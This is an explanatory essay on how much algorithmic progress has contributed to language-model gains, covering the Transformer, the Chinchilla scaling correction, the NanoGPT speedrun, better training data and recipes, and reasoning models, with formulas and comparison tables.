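In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues took the new step of removing the token-by-token part. To make this work, they ran many sets of attention weights side by side, divided the comparisons by √*d* to keep training stable, and added a signal for each token's position, because self-attention on its own ignores word order. It seems fair to call this one central insight, that attention was enough without token-by-token processing, built on three years of other people's work.

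### The puzzle of the 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended to text the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for images. They collected about 230 language models with published results on standard test texts and fitted a scaling law:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

*N*<sub>eff</sub> and *D*<sub>eff</sub> are the number of parameters and the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that changes at a constant rate every year. These factors represent improvements in both algorithms and data, which the formula can't separate. The fit gives the halving time of 8.4 months mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation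 naive, and their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and have since revised, tries to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. Gundlach's team took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

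| Modern component | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position signals | The original position signals | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU response function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of adjustments | Two other schedules | under 1.05× |

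The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55×, but reverting all four together had an effect of only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit that engine. Testing changes one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the overlap is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined effect of 2.7×.

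Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a total gain of 7.9× at this loss. Published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't test, including better training data, raise the total to about 76×, which still leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

### Why the advantage grows with scale

To look for the rest, the researchers trained modern Transformers and 2017-style Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the same collection of web text, in stretches of 128 tokens, and tuned the learning rates separately for each of the three families. They then fitted a power law to the *excess loss*, meaning the loss above 1.9. They take 1.9 to be the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

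| Family | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times as much |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times as much |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times as much |

The exponents look similar, but they lead to very different bills. Suppose the excess loss is $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old design and $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one. The two perform equally well when

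$$A\,C_{\text{old}}^{-a} = B\,C_{\text{new}}^{-b}.$$

Solving for $C_{\text{new}}$ and dividing it into $C_{\text{old}}$ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C_{\text{old}}^{\,1 - a/b}$$

If the two exponents are equal, $C_{\text{old}}$ is raised to the power zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with scale. When *a*/*b* is 0.7, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 2. The measured ratio, 0.067/0.093, is 0.72. The Transformer is therefore a *scale-dependent improvement*, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain increases with training compute.

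This formula expresses the gain in terms of the LSTM's compute. To find how far ahead a Transformer with a given budget is, we need the gain in terms of the Transformer's own compute. That gain grows faster, as $C_{\text{new}}^{\,b/a - 1}$, which is about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute, or 2.1 times for the 2017-style version. The 2023 totals below only make sense when the gain is measured this way.

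The growth was already visible within the experiments. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which it reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29× at a loss of 4.4, which took about 3 × 10¹⁶. Other estimates of the Transformer's gain vary widely:

| Estimate | Basis | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit, at 10²² FLOP | 6.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit, at 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2× (3.3× to 45.7×) |
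| Sanderson and colleagues | Published translation results from 2017 | 20× to 50× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, against a 2014 network | 61× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fitted curves, at 2017 levels of compute | 77× |

The translation figures are rough. Sanderson and colleagues get 50× by comparing a single Transformer with a group of convolutional networks whose answers are combined, rather than with a single LSTM. Training such a group takes more compute than training one network.

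The statistical estimate differs from the others. Ho and colleagues' formula gives the Transformer a fixed percentage reduction in loss and attributes all other algorithmic progress to a yearly trend. If the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, and compute grew over time, the formula would have included that growth in the yearly trend, as if it came from new inventions. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could change over time, and these fitted the data about as well. Published results alone can't show whether the gains came from the Transformer's growing advantage or from later inventions.

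### The Chinchilla correction

Another improvement left the network unchanged. Training a Transformer takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

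In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing power, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake to Kaplan's team studying small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training.

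Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Here is what the two rules give for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
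| 2020 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 2022 | 6 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The 2020 rule produces a huge model trained on far too little data. Under the 2022 rule, a developer could reach the same total of 0.53 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 3.7-fold reduction in compute.

This gain also grows with scale, because the 2020 rule moves further from the best split as budgets increase. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 and 4× for models the size of PaLM. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, which seems about right for the largest models, since GPT-3 and PaLM used fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

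### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers that follow the 2020 rule | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

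Because gains multiply, their shares must be calculated with logarithms, and ln 352 is 72% of ln 3,360. "Everything else" covers changes to the Transformer since 2017 and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. It excludes better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens.

The result depends heavily on the compute budget. PaLM had used nearly 200 times as much compute a year earlier, so the same curves imply a much larger gain for the biggest models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total algorithmic progress might be only about 20×, less than hardware gained in ten years of Moore's law.

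A total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The difference could come from data, from many small inventions that nobody tested, or from errors in the exponents. The gap may also be wider, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the 22,000 as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues started from 2014. Halving every eight months for the full eleven years would give more than 90,000.

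### Steady progress from a single idea

If most of the gain comes from one scale-dependent idea, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on what we compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design and increasingly large training budgets. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the algorithmic advantage of these models over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so by that comparison progress is zero.

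Nobody in this example invents anything after the first model. Someone who compared each year's model with an LSTM would still find exponential algorithmic progress, because the original idea's advantage grows with the budget. They might mistake this for a steady supply of new ideas and expect the progress to continue even if budgets stopped growing.

The Transformer's initial jump is separate from its effect on the later rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute doubles every six months, which combined with their algorithmic trend gives growth of about elevenfold a year. At that pace, a gain of 7.2× equals ten months of progress and a gain of 77× equals 22 months. The 2017 jump was therefore worth less than two years of progress on any of these estimates.

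The Transformer's faster improvement with compute may matter more. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's excess loss and 19% of a modern Transformer's. The same growth in spending therefore lowers the logarithm of the excess loss nearly 40% faster with a Transformer. This advantage lasts as long as the scaling law holds and developers keep spending more.

Historical records contain only weak evidence of the faster rate. Ho and colleagues compared the pace of algorithmic progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every one of those years, but markedly so only for 2017, and they don't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up.

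### How far to trust the reconstruction

The LSTM's exponent is probably the least reliable number here. Gundlach and colleagues tried hard to give the LSTM a fair chance. They followed a strong recipe from 2017, confirmed that a second layer made it worse, and dropped a standard technique that was raising its loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and few people have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings might steepen the LSTM's curve and shrink the gap. Stretches of 128 tokens probably favor the LSTM, though, because it has most trouble carrying information over long distances.

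Small errors in the exponents change the total greatly. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's is 25% narrower or wider than measured, the 2023 total falls to 485× or rises to 35,860×. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain. The total also differs between versions of the study. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, which discusses an earlier version, gives more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. The current fits imply roughly 7,500× at that scale.

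The 22,000 figure may also be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' formula assumes all developers have the same algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data and understates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let developers use less data, it overstates progress. In his simulations, the estimate for a true rate of 45% a year could be 16.5% or 93%.

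Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues actually overestimated the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the range of model sizes in their data. Applying his full correction to the yearly rate would cut the nine-year total from 22,000× to about 3×. That is less than the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues measured on tiny models, so the full correction is almost certainly too large.

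Other studies add little direct evidence on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from models' benchmark results, had too few suitable models to test whether that progress depends on scale. Sanderson and colleagues ran experiments on Transformers with about 50 and 110 million parameters, but didn't include an LSTM. They tested two changes to attention that they expected to help mainly at large scale. The compute-equivalent gains were 0.52× and 0.67× in the smaller model and 0.96× and 0.93× in the larger one, where a gain below 1× means the change made training less efficient.

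The direction fits the researchers' prediction, but two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger model's results are hard to reconcile with each other. Both changes gave a lower final loss than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain of at least 1× by the study's definition. Three changes that the researchers expected to help equally at every scale gave a combined gain of 3.5× in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one.

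The biggest uncertainty is how far the experimental results must be extrapolated to reach the scale of 2023 models. The Transformer's curve has to hold for about five orders of magnitude beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and the LSTM's has to hold even further. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a well-balanced 2017-style Transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly seven times what Google used to train PaLM. Epoch AI notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

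A partial check would take fairly little compute. The final experiments ran for three days on eight graphics processors. LSTMs trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would extend the measured curve by two or three orders of magnitude, and each would need less than a hundredth of the compute of a typical notable model from 2023.

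## The many small improvements since the Transformer

AI developers have found hundreds of improvements to language models since 2017, and few are famous. Some change the network or the training method, some make the code run faster, and others improve the text that models learn from. People who think AI advances incrementally say these improvements together matter more than any single insight.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

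The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has recorded such improvements one at a time since May 2024. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, all using eight graphics processors of the same type. The baseline is a Transformer with 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. Contestants may change almost anything except the text data, and must repeat their runs enough times to rule out luck.

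The first entry took 45 minutes. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, counts 82 records by April 2026 and a 33-fold total speed-up, which brings the time to about 82 seconds. Wang (2026) reported a further cut in June, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

The log in Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) gives the size of each early step. These were the five largest:

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Speed-up |
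|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary position signals | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× |
| 5 | October 2024 | Four changes to the network | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47× |
| 9 | November 2024 | Extra connections and other adjustments | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32× |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43× |

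Together, the five large steps made training five times faster, which is 46% of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale. The other 76 steps made it a further 6.6 times faster. Three of the five large steps combined several changes, so single ideas account for less of the progress than the table suggests.

Later progress was more even. After January 2025, 63 records together cut the time by 57%, with no single record cutting it by more than 8%. A 2025 post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, lists sixteen changes from part of this period and roughly estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds, with the largest accounting for a seventh of the total time saved.

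Small steps can also come in bursts. Training became six times faster over ten records set between 4 October and 19 November 2024. Contestants were mostly adopting techniques that other researchers had already published, though someone who saw only the first and last training times might suspect a breakthrough.

METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques imported unchanged from elsewhere sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6-fold. METR also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together sped up training about 21-fold and deeper ones about 1.5-fold, which multiply to roughly the total speed-up at the time, 31-fold. One researcher made these judgements with help from an AI model, so they are rough.

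### The one breakthrough in the speedrun

METR classed only Muon as a breakthrough. Language models store most of their parameters in grids of numbers called matrices, and each training step adds an adjustment to every matrix. In an adjustment, a few directions of change can be much stronger than the others. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong. If the proposed adjustment is $G = U\Sigma V^{T}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction, Muon replaces it with approximately $UV^{T}$.

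Calculating this exactly would take too long. Muon instead applies a cheap formula to the whole matrix five times, which changes each strength *s* as follows:

$$s \;\rightarrow\; 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

A direction that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears.

Jordan reports that Muon needs about 1.5 times less training text and adds less than 2% to the running time. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the rate used earlier, a 1.5-fold gain equals less than two months of progress. The developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted Muon. Muon had clear forerunners. Jordan had already worked out several of its details in a similar contest for small images, and two other researchers had suggested the repeated formula as a way to approximate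 an older method.

Not every gain in the speedrun carries over to larger models. Jordan enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and found it 2.5 times cheaper to train than a standard version of that size. The speed-up on the small model was 3.4- to 3.8-fold at that time.

### What another one per cent costs

METR estimates that each 1% improvement now costs about $2,500 in human labour. It interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which took 142 hours in total and improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code, then raised those estimates to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Before January 2025, when contestants mostly imported other people's work, 1% cost around $200.

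The true time per record is probably higher. One contestant said he had spent about another 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two men reported for the six records. The estimate also leaves out the time of the researchers whose papers inspired some of the changes.

Most of the time went into ideas that failed. The inventor of a new attention mechanism, which gained 3.1%, spent about three days trying some thirty ideas, most of which had no effect. One record took 25 hours and gained 0.7%, while another took five hours and gained 1.3%.

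More surprisingly, the cost of 1% barely rose as the time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Economists often model research with

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta},$$

where *A* is the level of technology (here, training speed), *R* is research effort, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Under this model, doubling the speed multiplies the labour needed for the next 1% by $2^{\beta}$. The speed doubled and the labour stayed about the same, so β was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, but it is good evidence that small improvements can keep coming for a long time after the obvious ones have gone.

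METR uses the $2,500 figure to measure how well AI agents do this work. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as human labour costing the same amount. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. METR gave each of six agents up to $10,000 and started them from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300. The best two made training only 1% to 1.5% faster, mainly by adjusting settings, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted just over half of that gain. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement is assumed to cost $1,000 in human labour, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120.

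### Better data and better training recipes

The speedrun can't measure the gains from better training data, because its rules keep the text fixed. A 2026 experiment measured them by combining training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. A recipe includes the network design, the rule for adjusting parameters and the other training settings. The researchers trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

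| | 2019 | 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7× | 1.24× |

OpenWebText consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb comes from a far larger collection, from which a trained filter picked the text most likely to improve a model.

This result is compatible with the finding that the Transformer produced most of the algorithmic progress up to 2023. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment's baseline includes the benefit of switching from LSTMs, which grows with scale. The researchers also chose the best model size for every compute budget, which excludes the gain from the Chinchilla correction. The experiment therefore measures only the smaller changes, which Gundlach and colleagues also found contributed little.

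The two studies also measured different things. Gundlach's team measured how well models predict text from one fixed collection, and cleaner training data may not help much with that. The other study used benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning, and a carefully filtered dataset contains more of both. In that experiment, models trained on the Pile did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the Pile's scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions were little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

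Data and recipe together gave 1.57-fold growth a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the separate gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold, so the gains overlap, at least when measured this way.

The results may not apply to the largest models. Poor text wastes much of a small network's limited capacity, while a large network has room to learn more. Many changes to training recipes are also meant to keep large runs stable or stop them from running out of memory. These changes would show almost no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP, even if a run a million times larger would fail without them.

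Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. As evidence, it cites spending on data, such as the revenue of over $1 billion at Surge AI, which sells human-made training data. Some of the apparent savings in compute come from *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

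### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train the largest GPT-2. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how this 600-fold fall might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's estimate | Share of the logarithmic total |
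|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 100% |

The hardware figure comes from a measured trend of 30% a year. The other three are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total, and he says he is no expert on training language models. The guesses still hold up fairly well against the later experiment with recipes and datasets, which gave 3.7-fold where Byrnes guessed five-fold and 12-fold where he guessed eight-fold. Without hardware, his figures multiply to 100-fold in seven years, or a little over 1.9-fold a year.

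Byrnes estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, together gave less than a tenfold gain. He allows up to threefold for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5-fold for the changes that Gundlach's team tested, and another twofold for later tricks such as Muon. He leaves out methods that let models handle much longer texts, which he thinks are important but can't quantify.

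### What the laboratories report

The companies that train the largest models describe faster progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains. Byrnes quotes him as saying they are often about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold, and occasionally about tenfold. Amodei guessed that they added up to about fourfold a year, compared with 1.68-fold in an estimate his team published in 2020.

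A fourfold gain every year for seven years would multiply to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. A commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not the whole period. Byrnes replied that three tenfold gains alone would multiply to 1,000-fold, before counting the smaller ones, and he thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000-fold.

Byrnes suspects that some of the gains are counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed and then doubles the number of chips. Communication between the chips becomes harder, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times faster, and the company has twice as many chips. Multiplying the two gives a threefold gain, but the company can do only twice as much useful computing as before.

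This objection works for improvements that only keep large clusters running efficiently. Figures collected by one of Byrnes's commenters suggest that large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used 30% to 55% of peak speed, so these improvements can't have given even a twofold lasting gain. But the objection doesn't apply to better network design or better data. Amodei did not say how much of his total came from each source, and nobody outside the companies can check.

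### How fast software improves each year

Published estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to about twentyfold. Most come from comparing models that different companies have released. Epoch AI's collection includes a high estimate by Scher and a lower one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, both from 2025.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and datasets combined, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
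| Ho and colleagues, 2024, with updated data | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Amodei | 4× | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The narrow range in the first row covers only the noise in one small experiment. The other ranges are wide mainly because few companies disclose how much computing power they use.

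*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how the uncertainty arises. Its researchers combined many benchmarks into one capability score and measured how much that score rises with training compute when the recipe stays the same. They then calculated how much extra computing would have produced each year's remaining improvement. The score rose by 0.297 a year beyond what more computing explained, and by 0.168 whenever the logarithm of compute rose by one, so the yearly gain was

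$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The slope from LLaMA 2 alone gives a gain of about fourfold, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives about twentyfold. The researchers don't know why the families differ so much.

Simpler methods can give badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, training would become more than 200 million times as efficient.

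Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year includes gains from training after the initial text-prediction stage, which most other estimates cover poorly. Over the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, that rate would compound to a millionfold gain. Epoch AI finds so large a gain hard to explain because the two models' network designs are fairly similar, and it looks to data and improvements that depend on scale for an explanation. The lower half of its range seems more plausible for gains that would remain if nobody increased training budgets or had a stronger model to learn from.

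### How uneven steps make a smooth trend

Independent gains multiply, so their logarithms add. Four 1.2-fold gains and one twofold gain combine to about 4.1-fold, close to Amodei's figure for a year. With three of the small gains instead of four, the total would be 3.5-fold, and with five it would be 5.0-fold. These years would look very similar on a logarithmic chart.

The trend becomes smoother as the number of gains increases. If the logarithmic gains have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the typical variation in the total of *n* independent gains, as a share of that total, is

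$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{n}}.$$

When the standard deviation of individual gains (σ) equals their mean (μ), the total of four gains varies by 50% and the total of 64 by about 12%. That is why progress over the last 63 speedrun records looks regular, even though individual records differed widely.

A tenfold gain, worth about ten months of progress, would be easier to notice. It still might not appear as a jump if companies adopted it at different times, or if it worked poorly at first and improved over several models.

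### What unpublished work could hide

Companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders could miss a large idea, but benchmark results put a rough limit on its size. In late 2025 the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 points of one another on the *Rosetta Stone* scale. The top score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so that gap amounted to about four or five months of progress. Ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points, or more than eight months of progress. A company that had released a model using a secret method as effective as ten times the compute should therefore have stood out, unless its rivals had made similar discoveries or used much more compute. This comparison doesn't cover unreleased models.

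An older comparison does suggest a hidden advantage. The commenter who collected the chip figures also compared Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two families of openly published models from 2023. Gopher matched their scores on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the training compute, and nothing in its published design obviously explains this. Byrnes suggests the training data could be the reason, because DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. Undisclosed training methods could also explain it.

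Public contests can't settle the question, because an idea that helps only at large scale wouldn't set a record on a model with 124 million parameters. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

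## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which are language models trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, AI has improved about twice as fast as before on several broad measures. Reasoning training is therefore the strongest recent candidate for an insight that changed the rate of progress.

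### How models learn to think for longer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, it can do only a few tokens' worth of arithmetic. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more, build on each result, and correct earlier mistakes. In the earlier 20-step example, a model that learned to correct half its mistakes would go from 80% to 90% reliability at each step, and its chance of finishing would rise from about 1% to 12%.

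By 2022 researchers could get some of this benefit by prompting a large model to work step by step. But a prompt only brings out habits that the model already has. Reasoning training gives the model practice:

1. The developer gives it a problem with an answer that a computer can check, such as a maths question or a programming task.
2. The model writes out many separate attempts.
3. A program checks the final answers and rewards the correct ones.
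4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the more successful attempts likelier.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the correct attempts. Nobody has to grade the individual steps. Over many problems, habits that tend to produce correct answers, such as checking a result, become more common.

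The method needed a capable model to start from, because if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepMind had already used reinforcement learning to train AlphaGo, and step-by-step prompting was two years old. The new part was combining the two on a large scale in a general language model. The idea spread quickly. In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and published its parameters for anyone to use.

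### What the idea was worth in computing power

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), estimates the gain at roughly tenfold. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to the compute used in pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute o1's score would require, then divided that by the figure for GPT-4o, the model o1 probably started from. The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold across several benchmarks and pairs of models.

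A tenfold gain equals about ten months of progress at the rate used earlier. Ho and Berg think this gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is doubtful because later experiments found a 77-fold gain from the Transformer even at 2017 levels of compute, though they measured text prediction rather than benchmark scores.

Ho and Berg think reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of the models they studied. But reasoning models are much more expensive to use because they write more tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its "extended thinking" setting multiplies that by another 10 to 20, so an answer can be 20 to 60 times as long. The user pays for the extra tokens every time. A compute-equivalent gain counts only training, so it leaves out this cost.

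Using the Claude models, Ho and Berg roughly estimate that reasoning training accounts for about half of the logarithmic gain and longer thinking for the other half, or about threefold each. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which they consider plausible but can't confirm. They also ignored other improvements made at the same time, which they think could lead them to underestimate the gain.

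The benefit varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models did much better on competition maths but hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Maths answers are easy to check, which makes maths well suited to reinforcement learning. But reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers.

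### How far ahead of the trend o1-preview was

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that a model of ability *C* scores

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where α determines how sharply the score rises with ability. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

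Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record before the first reasoning models. In the September 2026 figures from Epoch AI, o1-preview scored 135.8, a rise of 5.8 points in 12 weeks. The size of the jump depends on the earlier trend:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Record scores from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| Line fitted to the best non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | 6 | about 9 months |
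| Longer trend in record scores, from December 2021 | 8.3 | about 6 months |

The middle row uses the September 2024 gap of 4.7 points between the lines fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other rows use o1-preview's own score.

The figure of 1.7 years is probably too high. GPT-4 was a large advance, about 7 points above the best model of a year earlier, so a trend that starts there looks unusually slow. Six to nine months is more plausible and close to the ten months implied by Ho and Berg's estimate. Even so, o1-preview's score is uncertain by several points in either direction.

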